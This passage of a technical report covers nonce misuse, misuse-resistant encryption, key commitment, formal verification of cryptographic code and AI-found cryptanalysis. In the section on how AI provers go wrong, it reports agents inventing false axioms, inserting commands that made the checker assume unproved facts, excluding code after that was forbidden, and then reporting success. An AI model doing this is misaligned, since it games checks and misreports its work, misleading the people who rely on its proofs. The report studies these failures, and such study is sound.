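About 70,000 more servers seemed to pick their nonces at random. This is much less dangerous, because a repeat becomes likely only after terabytes of data on one connection, and most web servers close a connection well before then. The scan also found Check Point devices whose nonces only looked random. A circuit generated these nonces by running through every nonzero 64-bit value before repeating any. This is as safe as a counter, because GCM needs nonces to be unique but not unpredictable. A sample of nonces can't always show whether a device picks them at random or ensures that they don't repeat.

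TLS 1.3 no longer lets programmers choose how to generate nonces. Both sides calculate each nonce from the record's sequence number and a secret value from the handshake, and they never transmit the nonce.

### A repeated nonce in ECDSA

ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves, also needs a nonce for each signature. Here the nonce has to be secret and uniformly random as well as unique. Let G be a public point in a group of n elements, d the private key and h the hash of the message. The signer picks a nonce u and computes r, the x-coordinate of uG modulo n. The signature is r together with

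s = (h + r·d) / u modulo n.

If the signer uses u for two messages, both signatures have the same r, so anyone can spot the repeat. Subtracting the two equations removes d:

u = (h1 − h2) / (s1 − s2), and then d = (s1·u − h1) / r.

In a toy example with n = 11 and r = 5, suppose the hashes are 2 and 6 and the signatures are 7 and 8. The nonce is (6 − 2) / (8 − 7) = 4. Then 7 × 4 − 2 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. The private key must be 3, because 5 × 3 = 15 is also 4 modulo 11.

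The PlayStation 3 runs only software that carries Sony's signature. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same nonce for every signature, which allowed the group to calculate Sony's private key. Anyone with that key could sign software that the console would accept as Sony's own.

Signers can avoid the problem by computing the nonce from the private key and the message with a pseudorandom function. Signing the same message twice then gives the same signature, and different messages get unrelated nonces. Ed25519 works this way, and a 2013 internet standard describes the method for ECDSA. But the function's output has to cover the whole range of possible nonces. PuTTY, an SSH program, used a 512-bit hash to produce nonces for a 521-bit curve, so the first nine bits were always zero. In 2024 Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann showed that about 60 of the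 resulting signatures were enough to recover a private key.

Deterministic signing is also vulnerable to an attacker who can cause hardware faults. If a device signs one message twice and a fault changes the hash in one run, the two signatures share a nonce but not a hash, and the attacker can compute the key using the algebra above. Many designers now add fresh randomness to the function's input. If the random number generator fails, the scheme falls back to deterministic signing.

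### Counters, random nonces and their limits

For encryption, a counter is the simplest way to avoid repeating a nonce, but the sender must never lose track of the last value used. A device restored from a backup, a copied virtual machine or two servers that share a key can all repeat values. A counter can also wrap around if the variable that holds it is too small. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports this problem in the library hpke-rs.

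Random nonces need no memory, but they collide sooner than many people expect:

| Nonce | Messages under one key | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, random | 2^28 | 0.2% |
| 64-bit, random | 2^32 | 39% |
| 96-bit, random | 2^32 | about 2^-33 |
| 192-bit, random | 2^64 | below 2^-64 |
| 64-bit counter | 2^64 | 0, if the sender never resets it |

The GCM standard allows at most 2^32 messages per key with random 96-bit nonces. This limit is separate from the data limits discussed earlier, and a sender has to respect both.

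### Encryption that tolerates a repeat

Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton proposed in 2006 to make the damage from a repeat small instead of relying on callers to avoid it. Their construction, called synthetic IV or SIV, uses two keys:

1. The sender applies a pseudorandom function under one key to the nonce, any additional data and the complete message. The 128-bit result V serves as the tag.
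2. The sender encrypts the message in counter mode under the other key, with V as the starting value.
3. The receiver decrypts with V, computes the function again and rejects the message if the result differs from V.

In the security game for this property, called misuse resistance, the attacker may reuse nonces and must distinguish the real scheme from an ideal one that answers encryption requests with random strings and rejects every forgery. The proof first replaces the pseudorandom function with a random one. Any change to the nonce, the data or the message then produces an unrelated V, so the pads differ even when the nonce repeats. A forger has to guess V for a new input, and each guess succeeds with probability 2^-128. The bound also includes a birthday term for the chance that two counter sequences overlap.

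If two messages share a nonce and additional data, SIV still lets an eavesdropper learn whether they are identical. Like most encryption, it also reveals their length. Revealing exact repeats may be harmless when messages are long and varied, but if a sensor sends only "open" or "closed" and its nonce is stuck, an eavesdropper sees every change of state. An attacker who can have chosen messages encrypted under the same nonce can also test a guess at a complete message, though not at one part of it at a time.

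With SIV, the sender must read the whole message before it can output any ciphertext. Any design that leaks as little as SIV when a nonce repeats has the same limitation. If the start of the ciphertext didn't depend on the end of the message, two messages with the same beginning would give ciphertexts with the same beginning whenever the nonce repeated. SIV therefore suits files and short packets better than live streams or devices with little memory.

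AES-GCM-SIV, which the Internet Research Task Force published in 2019, implements the idea with components similar to GCM's and derives new keys from each nonce. Encryption is slower than with GCM because it requires an extra pass over the data, but it is still fast. The 2015 paper on AES-GCM-SIV's predecessor reported less than one processor cycle per byte.

A less ambitious change is to limit the damage a repeated nonce does to authentication. *Galois Counter Mode with Strong Secure Tags (GCM-SST)* (Campagna, Maximov and Preuß Mattsson, 2026) proposes a variant of GCM that derives two fresh authentication keys from each nonce, so an attacker who recovers the keys for one nonce cannot use them to alter messages sent under another. Encrypting two messages under the same nonce still reveals their XOR.

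### Key commitment

Some callers assume that a ciphertext which passes verification under one key will fail under every other key. The standard definition of authenticated encryption doesn't guarantee this. It covers only keys that honest users pick at random and the attacker doesn't know, so it doesn't restrict what an attacker can do with keys they choose themselves.

With GCM, such an attacker can easily make one ciphertext that is valid under two keys. Let H1 and H2 be the authentication keys, and M1 and M2 the two masks for the chosen nonce. The attacker knows both encryption keys and can compute all four. A one-block ciphertext C gets the same tag under both keys if C·H1² + L·H1 + M1 equals C·H2² + L·H2 + M2, and solving for C gives

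C = (L·(H1 + H2) + M1 + M2) / (H1² + H2²).

In a longer ciphertext, the attacker needs only one block to balance the equation and can use the rest for content.

In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs, Thomas Ristenpart and Joanne Woodage attacked Facebook Messenger's system for reporting abuse by building a ciphertext that decrypted to an abusive picture under one key and a harmless one under another. The recipient saw the abusive picture, but the report to Facebook contained only the harmless one. In 2021 Julia Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart used the same weakness to guess passwords. If a server derives its key from a password, an attacker can test many candidate passwords at once by sending a single ciphertext that is valid under all of their keys. The server's reaction shows whether the password is among them.

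An encryption scheme is key-committing if it is infeasible to find a ciphertext that decrypts successfully under two different keys. A designer can add this property by sending a collision-resistant hash of the key with each ciphertext, which adds a few dozen bytes. A scheme can resist nonce misuse without being key-committing, as AES-GCM-SIV does. An assessor should therefore check for key commitment separately wherever users choose keys, derive them from passwords or try several keys on one message.

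### NIST's plans for new modes

NIST, the US standards agency, has accepted that telling callers to be careful with nonces is not enough. Sönmez Turan (2026), in *Advances in NIST Symmetric-Key Standards*, lists nonce misuse in AES-GCM as a major remaining risk and notes growing demand for commitment. NIST's existing series of AES standards includes GCM but not AES-GCM-SIV.

NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) says that the revision of GCM will drop tags shorter than 96 bits, and proposes a wider variant, wGCM. wGCM would use a version of AES with 256-bit blocks, which leaves room for 192-bit nonces. Callers could then pick nonces at random for up to 2^64 messages with a collision chance of at most 2^-64. This would make accidental repeats far less likely, but it would not protect a device that resets its nonce, as WPA2 clients did. NIST had not yet written a draft when it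 published the call in June 2026.

The other part is more ambitious: NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) proposes three modes called accordions, based on Google's HCTR2 design. An accordion acts like a block cipher whose block is as long as the message, so changing any bit scrambles the entire output. A sender could append a string of zeros to the message before encrypting, and the receiver would reject anything that didn't end in those zeros after decryption. If the sender repeated a nonce, an observer could tell only whether an entire message had been repeated, as with SIV. NIST also wants the modes to support key commitment. Two would use ordinary AES, one of them for larger amounts of data, and the third would use a cipher with 256-bit blocks.

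### How often callers get it wrong

New modes help only programs that call them correctly. In 2013, Manuel Egele and colleagues found that 88% of the 11,748 Android apps they examined misused at least one cryptographic interface, according to Elsayed, Fulton and Yang's *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026). Typical errors are using fixed keys, predictable initialization vectors or electronic codebook mode. In 2014, David Lazar and colleagues found that 83% of 269 published cryptographic vulnerabilities came from applications misusing a library and 17% from the libraries themselves.

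AI models that write code make some of the same mistakes. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, asked two models for Java programs that perform 12 security tasks, such as deriving a key from a password. Of the programs that compiled and used the required interface, 36.6% of those by GPT-5.5 and 58.5% of those by Llama 3.3 contained a known kind of misuse. An earlier study of ChatGPT on the same tasks had found a rate of about 70%. No errors were detected in either model's programs for digital signatures or public-key encryption. Most errors came in tasks that require several security decisions the request doesn't mention, such as choosing a salt and an iteration count.

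These figures probably overstate the risk from current coding agents. Lu and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, and each model had to write its program in one attempt, without seeing compiler errors or test results.

Elsayed and colleagues asked three older models for 240 Rust programs that encrypt with AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 compiled, and the analysis flagged 32 of those (57%). That headline figure needs even more care, because all 32 had the same moderate problem, a possible crash on a malformed ciphertext. Only one program reused a nonce, and one had a key written into the source code. Asking the models to first explain how to generate nonces safely lowered the share of programs that compiled to 4 of 60. Many of those that failed called functions that don't exist.

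An instruction to write secure, modern code lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points, but Llama's by only 5.2. Supplying relevant documentation and examples worked better, and the best search methods reduced misuse by 22 to 33 points. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of common mistakes, they detected no misuse in 1,016 valid programs. However, they graded the programs on those same mistakes, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle others. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) instead changes a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers compared 48,000 pairs of secure and insecure programs to find a suitable direction. Adding this direction to the activations raised the rate of secure code by 5 to 15 points across five models.

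AI models can also find such errors. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in how several major cryptographic libraries implemented their algorithms.

### Whether safer interfaces reduce errors

An interface can make some mistakes impossible. The Rust libraries in Elsayed and colleagues' study check the length of a nonce when the program compiles, but not whether the program has used it before. In the study's one case of reuse, the program generated a nonce securely and then passed it to two encryption calls. Google's library Tink generates the nonce inside the encryption function and returns it as part of the ciphertext, so a caller has no nonce to reuse.

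The best evidence about human programmers comes from a 2017 experiment by Yasemin Acar and colleagues, who gave 256 Python developers short tasks using one of five cryptographic libraries. Libraries with fewer choices kept developers from picking insecure parameters. But developers also struggled with simple libraries that had poor documentation, lacked examples or offered no help with related jobs such as storing keys. In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, developers wrongly believed it was secure.

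This supports moving as many duties as possible from the caller into the library, starting with the choice of algorithm and nonce. Key storage is harder to move, because the library can't control where a program keeps its secrets. Tink would have prevented the repeated nonce in Elsayed and colleagues' sample, but a determined programmer can still put a key in the source code.

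## Checking that the running code matches what was proved

A caller who follows every rule still depends on the library's code. The proofs so far are about schemes on paper or formal models of protocols, but an attacker deals with machine code running on a processor. Formal verification of code tries to connect the two. Someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tested.

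### From the theorem to the processor

Four links connect a security theorem to a running program. A project can prove a link or simply trust it.

| Link | What a proof would establish | What can go wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Security theorem to specification | The specification describes the scheme that the theorem covers | The specification omits a step or a check |
| Specification to source code | The source code does what the specification requires, for every input | An ordinary programming bug |
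| Source code to machine code | The compiler preserved the program's meaning | A compiler bug, or an optimization that exposes secrets through timing |
| Machine code to hardware | The processor carries out each instruction as the model describes | A faulty chip, or leaks through power use |

HACL* is a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. Researchers wrote about 245,000 lines in a language called F*, whose checker confirmed that this source code matches its specifications, which are mathematical descriptions of the algorithms. A tool called KaRaMeL translated it into about 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which ordinary compilers then processed. According to Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), users still have to trust F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler, and any system libraries or unverified code. In nine years, the developers twice found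 errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that come with KaRaMeL, for example on platforms that the developers had not tested.

Proving that source code matches a specification is hard because fast code looks very different from the standard it implements. As Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains, programmers rearrange the arithmetic, process several numbers at once and tune the code for each processor.

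Some teams avoid trusting the compiler by proving theorems about machine code directly. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues say they work at this level partly to limit how much has to be trusted. The proof then needs a formal model of the processor's instructions, which someone has to check against the real processor.

An assessor can tell which links a project proves from what its main theorem is about. If the theorem is about functions in F* or Rust, the guarantee still depends on the compiler being correct. If it is about the bytes of an executable, the guarantee doesn't depend on the compiler, but the theorem covers only that executable.

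### What "verified" can mean

Projects use the word "verified" for guarantees of very different strength. The encryption scheme from the start of the report, which sends (r, F_k(r) XOR m), can illustrate three of them:

- Memory safety means that the program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. This rules out many of the bugs that let attackers take over a computer. But a program that sends m unencrypted can be memory-safe too.
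- Functional correctness means that the program outputs exactly what its specification prescribes. This rules out arithmetic mistakes, but a program can also implement an insecure scheme such as electronic codebook mode perfectly.
- Protocol security means that no feasible attacker wins the security game against the program. Proving it takes a security theorem as well as a proof that the code implements the scheme in that theorem.

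A functional specification can be much weaker than it looks. De Moura describes how an AI model converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files under one gigabyte. A program that left every file unchanged would meet the same specification. A theorem that decryption recovers the message would also hold for a program that doesn't encrypt.

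None of the three guarantees covers timing. Suppose a receiver checks a 16-byte authentication tag against the correct tag byte by byte and stops at the first difference. The function is correct, but an attacker who can measure how long it runs can find the tag one byte at a time, in at most 4,096 attempts. A constant-time proof shows that two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. Bhargavan warns that compilers can introduce secret-dependent branches into code written to run in constant time. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written entirely by AI models, avoids this by using assembly throughout. It comes with Lean proofs of correctness and constant-time behavior for six families of processors.

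### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust. For newer algorithms such as ML-KEM, Cryspen's programmers write Rust code, and the tool hax translates it into F* for verification. On February 5, 2026, Nadim Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later. Symbolic Software then published three more errors, this time in specifications and proofs.

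The count later rose to thirteen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) places nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications or proofs. That paper and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* both call the developer "CE Labs", but the reply that Symbolic Software quotes is Bhargavan's post on Cryspen's website.

One bug in unverified code concerned X25519, a key exchange that works like the one in Bluetooth pairing but on another curve. Its private numbers are always multiples of 8, and a few points give zero when multiplied by 8. An attacker who supplies such a point as a public key therefore knows that the shared secret will be zero. The library hpke-rs, which Signal uses, lacked the required check for a zero result. A flawless proof of the multiplication would not have revealed this, because zero is the correct result for those points. The nine bugs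 also include a nonce counter in hpke-rs that could wrap around and a byte-order mistake that caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol.

One specification error was in the step that expands ML-KEM's shortened ciphertexts. To shorten a ciphertext, the sender rounds numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits each. To expand a d-bit value y, the standard computes 3329·y/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for shortening, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the result should be 0, but the specification gave 832. The two formulas disagree on every input at all the sizes ML-KEM uses except 11 bits, where they disagree on 640 of the 2,048 inputs. Symbolic Softwareslightly overstates this by saying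 that they disagree on every input at every size.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so this error did no direct harm to users. A complete proof would have exposed it, because no valid proof can show that correct code computes the wrong function. But the build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking its proofs, while the project's status page listed the module as fully verified.

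The false proof was for a lemma stating that a function that reads 12-bit numbers returns only numbers that fit in one bit. A developer had apparently copied the limit from the function that reads single bits. Again, F* never checked the lemma, because the build skips slow proofs by default. According to Symbolic Software, nothing in the repository ever enabled them.

In the February 12 reply, Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs, both in unverified code, and took the blame for one. Bhargavan argued that even verified libraries always need testing and review, and that verification lets reviewers concentrate on the parts without proofs. The reply also described libcrux as a pre-release library with documented limits, and promised clearer documentation. It stated that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and Symbolic Software took that as an invitation to look for some.

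The evidence partly supports both sides. In the three cases that Symbolic Software described after the reply, the Rust code was correct. The bugs that could harm users were in unverified code, as Bhargavan's experience with HACL* would suggest. But a user who relied on the status page would have believed that F* had checked proofs it had skipped. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the repository must pass verification again, which is hard to reconcile with those build settings.

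Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but the projects differed considerably in how they documented the scope of their proofs, ran the proofs automatically and explained the limits to users.

A later paper examines hax itself. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, describes three ways in which a proof about the translated F* code can fail to cover the Rust code:

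- The translation changes what the program means.
- The F* version of an operation is an unproved assumption that places no condition on the result.
- A programmer uses a special command to insert a fact without proof.

Kobeissi wrote five insecure programs to demonstrate these problems. Each compiles, passes its functional tests and goes through hax without a warning. The flaws are deliberate, so the programs don't show that libcrux contains similar ones. They matter most to an assessor who has to consider that the code's author may be careless or dishonest.

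### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released proofs about Signal's machine code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a model of 64-bit ARM instructions.

Lean checks the 6.5 million lines, but people have to check the 26,000. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's statement that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents also audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for a second look by a human. That saved a lot of time, but the experts had to rely on the agents to notice what was suspicious.

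The work covers PQXDH, the handshake whose design researchers had already analyzed, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. It includes two kinds of proof with different assumptions:

- The symbolic proofs make the usual assumption of perfect encryption. One of them shows that the handshake's secret stays safe from an attacker who later gets a quantum computer.
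- The computational proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic components are secure. They cover only attackers without a quantum computer. They show that messages stay confidential and authentic, that a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a temporary break-in.

The guarantee against quantum attackers therefore doesn't bound their probability of success, and it covers only the handshake. The earlier CryptoVerif proof for PQXDH covers quantum attackers in the computational model, but it applies to the protocol's description, not the machine code.

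To test the system, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into the code. In both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the altered program violates a symbolic security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications aren't so weak that any program would meet them. But the test used only two bugs, both known in advance, so it can't show how many other mistakes the specifications would catch.

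The theorems concern one executable, which EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes as a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the researchers built it for Linux from version 0.105.4 of the library. They left out group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels, key generation and multi-device use. They expect the results to carry over to the apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. The proofs don't cover WhatsApp's software, which also uses the Signal protocol.

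Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect protocol-level security with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The claim needs those qualifications because earlier researchers had verified protocols in machine code. For example, Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework for verifying protocols in ARM and RISC-V machine code.

De Moura explains that a project called Signal Shot will instead translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and prove the translation correct there. A proof at that level can apply to every processor that Signal supports, but users have to trust the translator and the Rust compiler.

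### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and the company Theorem worked on many more programs but proved weaker properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

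A typical theorem states that a test program built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. This is a large improvement on testing, because generated inputs can reach only a tiny fraction of those cases. But the programs run in a single thread on RISC-V processors, while most phones and servers use ARM or x86. The theorem also doesn't cover parts of the library that the test program never calls.

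An assessor should compare the size limit with the inputs the real system accepts, because some bugs appear only at large sizes. For example, the nonce counter in hpke-rs wraps around only after 2^32 messages. That bug causes no memory error, so a proof of memory safety would not rule it out, whatever its size limit.

### How AI provers go wrong

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, as ShannonProver's developers do, that the checker will reject any nonsense an AI model writes. This is right as long as the model can change only the proof. If it can also add axioms, write specifications or alter the checker's settings, it can solve an easier problem and have the result accepted as a solution to the original one.

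*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that uses AI agents to verify Rust code. During its development, the researchers removed the proofs from a verified version of curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses, and told an agent to write new ones. After 52 hours, the agent reported that 97.1% of the library was done. A manual audit then found that eleven of its results rested on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of the eleven axioms were false. Five other proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in neighboring modules.

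The invented axioms had conclusions about values that their conditions didn't determine. For example, suppose an agent needs to know that the addition function returns a + b, but writes the axiom "c equals a + b" for all numbers a, b and c. This axiom implies that 1 + 1 = 3.

The instructions had told the agent not to add axioms or break other modules, but nothing enforced these rules. A program enforced only one rule, that the specification must stay the same, and that rule held for all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. In a new session, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven properties for $45.

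The final version of CryptoProver has eight automatic checks, including one for new axioms and one for damage to neighboring modules. It wrote the library's internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for about $467, while the original verification took three people five months. But CryptoProver started from finished specifications of the library's public functions and a collection of trusted facts about the arithmetic.

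Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes another project, in which AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. The checker accepted all 49,280 proof obligations, but some of the programs still had serious defects:

- The encryption scheme FrodoKEM packs two, three or four bits of a message into each number, depending on the security level. The agent's program always packed two. It passed the published tests for the lowest level and failed only at the higher ones.
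- In SSH, each side derives a session key by hashing the shared secret K, the exchange hash H, a letter X that labels the key's purpose, and a session identifier. The agent swapped H and X. The handshake still succeeded, because it doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program talked to OpenSSH. Two copies of the agent's program would have made the same mistake and understood each other.

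For both programs, the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows and reads outside an array, so the defects don't contradict the proofs. They do show that readers can tell little about what was proved from a large number of proof obligations.

The agents also tried to get around the checker. When one could not finish a proof for ML-KEM, it inserted commands that made the checker assume the missing facts, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded parts of the code from verification instead. Human reviewers had to catch both, because some code legitimately needs to be excluded.

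### What an assessor should ask for

A developer who calls software verified should be able to provide the following:

1. The main theorem and its specification, with a record of who compared the specification with the standard. If the specification can run as a program, the assessor should also try it on the standard's test values. Expanding a zero would have exposed the ML-KEM error in libcrux immediately.
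2. The exact version, compiler, settings and processor that the proof covers, and a way to confirm that the product contains the same code.
3. A list of all axioms and skipped proofs, produced by the checker itself instead of copied from a status page. When Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic reported that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's mathematical library.
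4. The log of a complete run with every module switched on, and instructions for repeating it from a fresh copy. A second, independent checker reduces the risk from bugs in the first.
5. A list of the code without proofs, including wrappers, random number generation and alternative versions for older processors. The developer should have tested this code on every supported platform and against programs written by other people.
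6. Timing tests or proofs for the compiled program, if an attacker could measure how long it runs.
7. All limits on input size, number of messages, threads and devices, to compare with how customers use the product.
8. A demonstration that the proof fails when someone puts a known bug back into the code.

If the developer can't provide the axioms and the log, the assessor should disregard the claim of verification and judge the software by its tests and reviews.

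## Judging the guarantee against a superhuman attacker

The checks described so far compare a theorem with a system, but they don't show whether the guarantee would hold against an attacker far more capable than any human. This question became practical in 2026, when AI systems began to find mathematical weaknesses that human experts had missed.

### What "every attacker" already includes

For the encryption scheme at the start of the report, the theorem covers every algorithm A that runs for at most t steps and requests at most q encryptions:

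Adv_enc(A) ≤ 2ε + q(q−1)/2^129.

Here ε is the largest advantage that any distinguisher with about the same resources has against the pseudorandom function F.

A can be a program that a person wrote, a program that a superhuman AI wrote, or the AI itself, choosing each message based on earlier ciphertexts. In the last case, the AI's thinking counts toward the t steps. Greater intelligence can only help the attacker choose a better A, and the bound already holds for the best one.

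However, nobody knows the value of ε. Cryptographers believe it is small because people have attacked functions like AES for decades without success. A more intelligent attacker can't change ε, but it may find an algorithm that people missed. The theorem would still be true, but it would guarantee less than cryptographers had thought.

Hash functions are an exception. SHA-256 condenses inputs of any length to 256 bits, so some pairs of inputs must collide, and a short program that prints such a pair must exist. The usual assumption that no efficient algorithm finds collisions is therefore false if it covers every algorithm. It can only mean that nobody knows a collision or a feasible way to find one, and a more intelligent attacker could change that.

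A superhuman attacker can use more computation than the designer allowed for, find a better algorithm for the problem the proof assumes is hard, or do something the security game does not model.

### More computation

Suppose an attacker can test 10^21 keys per second. Trying all 2^128 keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, takes 3.4 × 10^17 seconds, or roughly 10^10 years. With a million times as much hardware, it would still take about 10,000 years. Some of the weaker guarantees discussed earlier would not last nearly as long:

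| Target | Steps | Time at 10^21 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| One particular 128-bit key | 2^128 | 11 billion years |
| Any one of 2^32 users' 128-bit keys | 2^96 | 2.5 years |
| One 80-bit key | 2^80 | 20 minutes |
| Full Domain Hash, as guaranteed by its original proof | 2^68 | 0.3 seconds |

The last row means only that the original proof doesn't rule out forging a signature in 0.3 seconds, not that anyone could do it. A loose bound therefore matters more as attackers get faster.

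A quantum computer needs only about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key, but it has to perform them one after another, which would take several centuries at a billion steps per second. Dividing the search among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster. A 256-bit key raises the number of steps to about 2^128.

### Better algorithms

HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review in a US standards competition when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a faster way to recover its private keys. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they had not determined whether anyone could find one efficiently, and Claude found one. Developing the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

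The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. The attack still takes exponential time, so it would not contradict an asymptotic hardness assumption. But restoring the intended security would mean doubling the key size, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

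The same model also attacked weakened versions of ciphers. It sped up the best attack of its type on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still needs about 2^105 chosen messages. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while Claude's needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour. Neither attack works on the full cipher, but both help show how much safety margin is left.

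#### Lattices

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If each structured block has size n and the number of blocks stays fixed, the algorithm's running time is n^O(log n), which grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

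The exponent contains an unspecified constant, c, so the formula, like an asymptotic proof, doesn't give a number for a particular key size. With n = 256, the value of n^(c·log₂ n) is 2^64 if c is 1 and 2^1024 if c is 16. The panel estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, so older attacks still need far fewer operations. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who already use these schemes to change nothing for now, although the panel expects the attack to improve.

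Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and no better non-quantum attack on structured ones. The panel considers this meaningful evidence that the main systems based on unstructured lattices will resist quantum computers. A failed search is stronger evidence if it was thorough, so the panel asks AI companies to publish what they tried, what resisted attack and how much effort they spent.

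#### A conjecture about running time

OpenAI has also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on for years. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. CIRG mentions that the refutation led to non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. A conjecture can therefore be false even after a long record of failed attempts to refute it.

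#### The unnamed weaknesses

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are more worrying because they affect cryptography in use. The two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

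The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so an assessor can't tell which hardness assumptions have weakened or by how much. The call for a faster transition suggests that the problem lies in the older public-key schemes that the new standards replace, but the statement doesn't confirm this. Until the details are public, a calculation based on the best published attack on such a scheme may overestimate its security.

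#### Full-strength and weakened schemes

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them unsuccessful entries in US standards competitions. To succeed, a model had to write a program that won a standard security game.

The most relevant results concern 142 schemes that, with a few exceptions, had no published practical attack. The models broke 14 of these at full strength. Ten fell to programming errors in the official code and two to gaps in the specification. Only two had a flaw in the design itself:

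- SpoC, an authenticated encryption method, omits its initial scrambling step if both the message and the additional data are empty. With two encryption requests, an attacker can learn the internal state and work backward to the key. Two models found this attack independently.
- KINDI, a key encapsulation mechanism, omits the step in which ML-KEM's receiver encrypts the decrypted message again as a check. Its designers had published a proof that this was safe because only one ciphertext could lead to a given key. That claim was false. The strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, altered ciphertexts slightly and used the receiver's reactions to recover the private key.

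Both attacks stay within the security game, so a correct theorem about that game would have ruled them out. KINDI's designers had a proof, but it was wrong.

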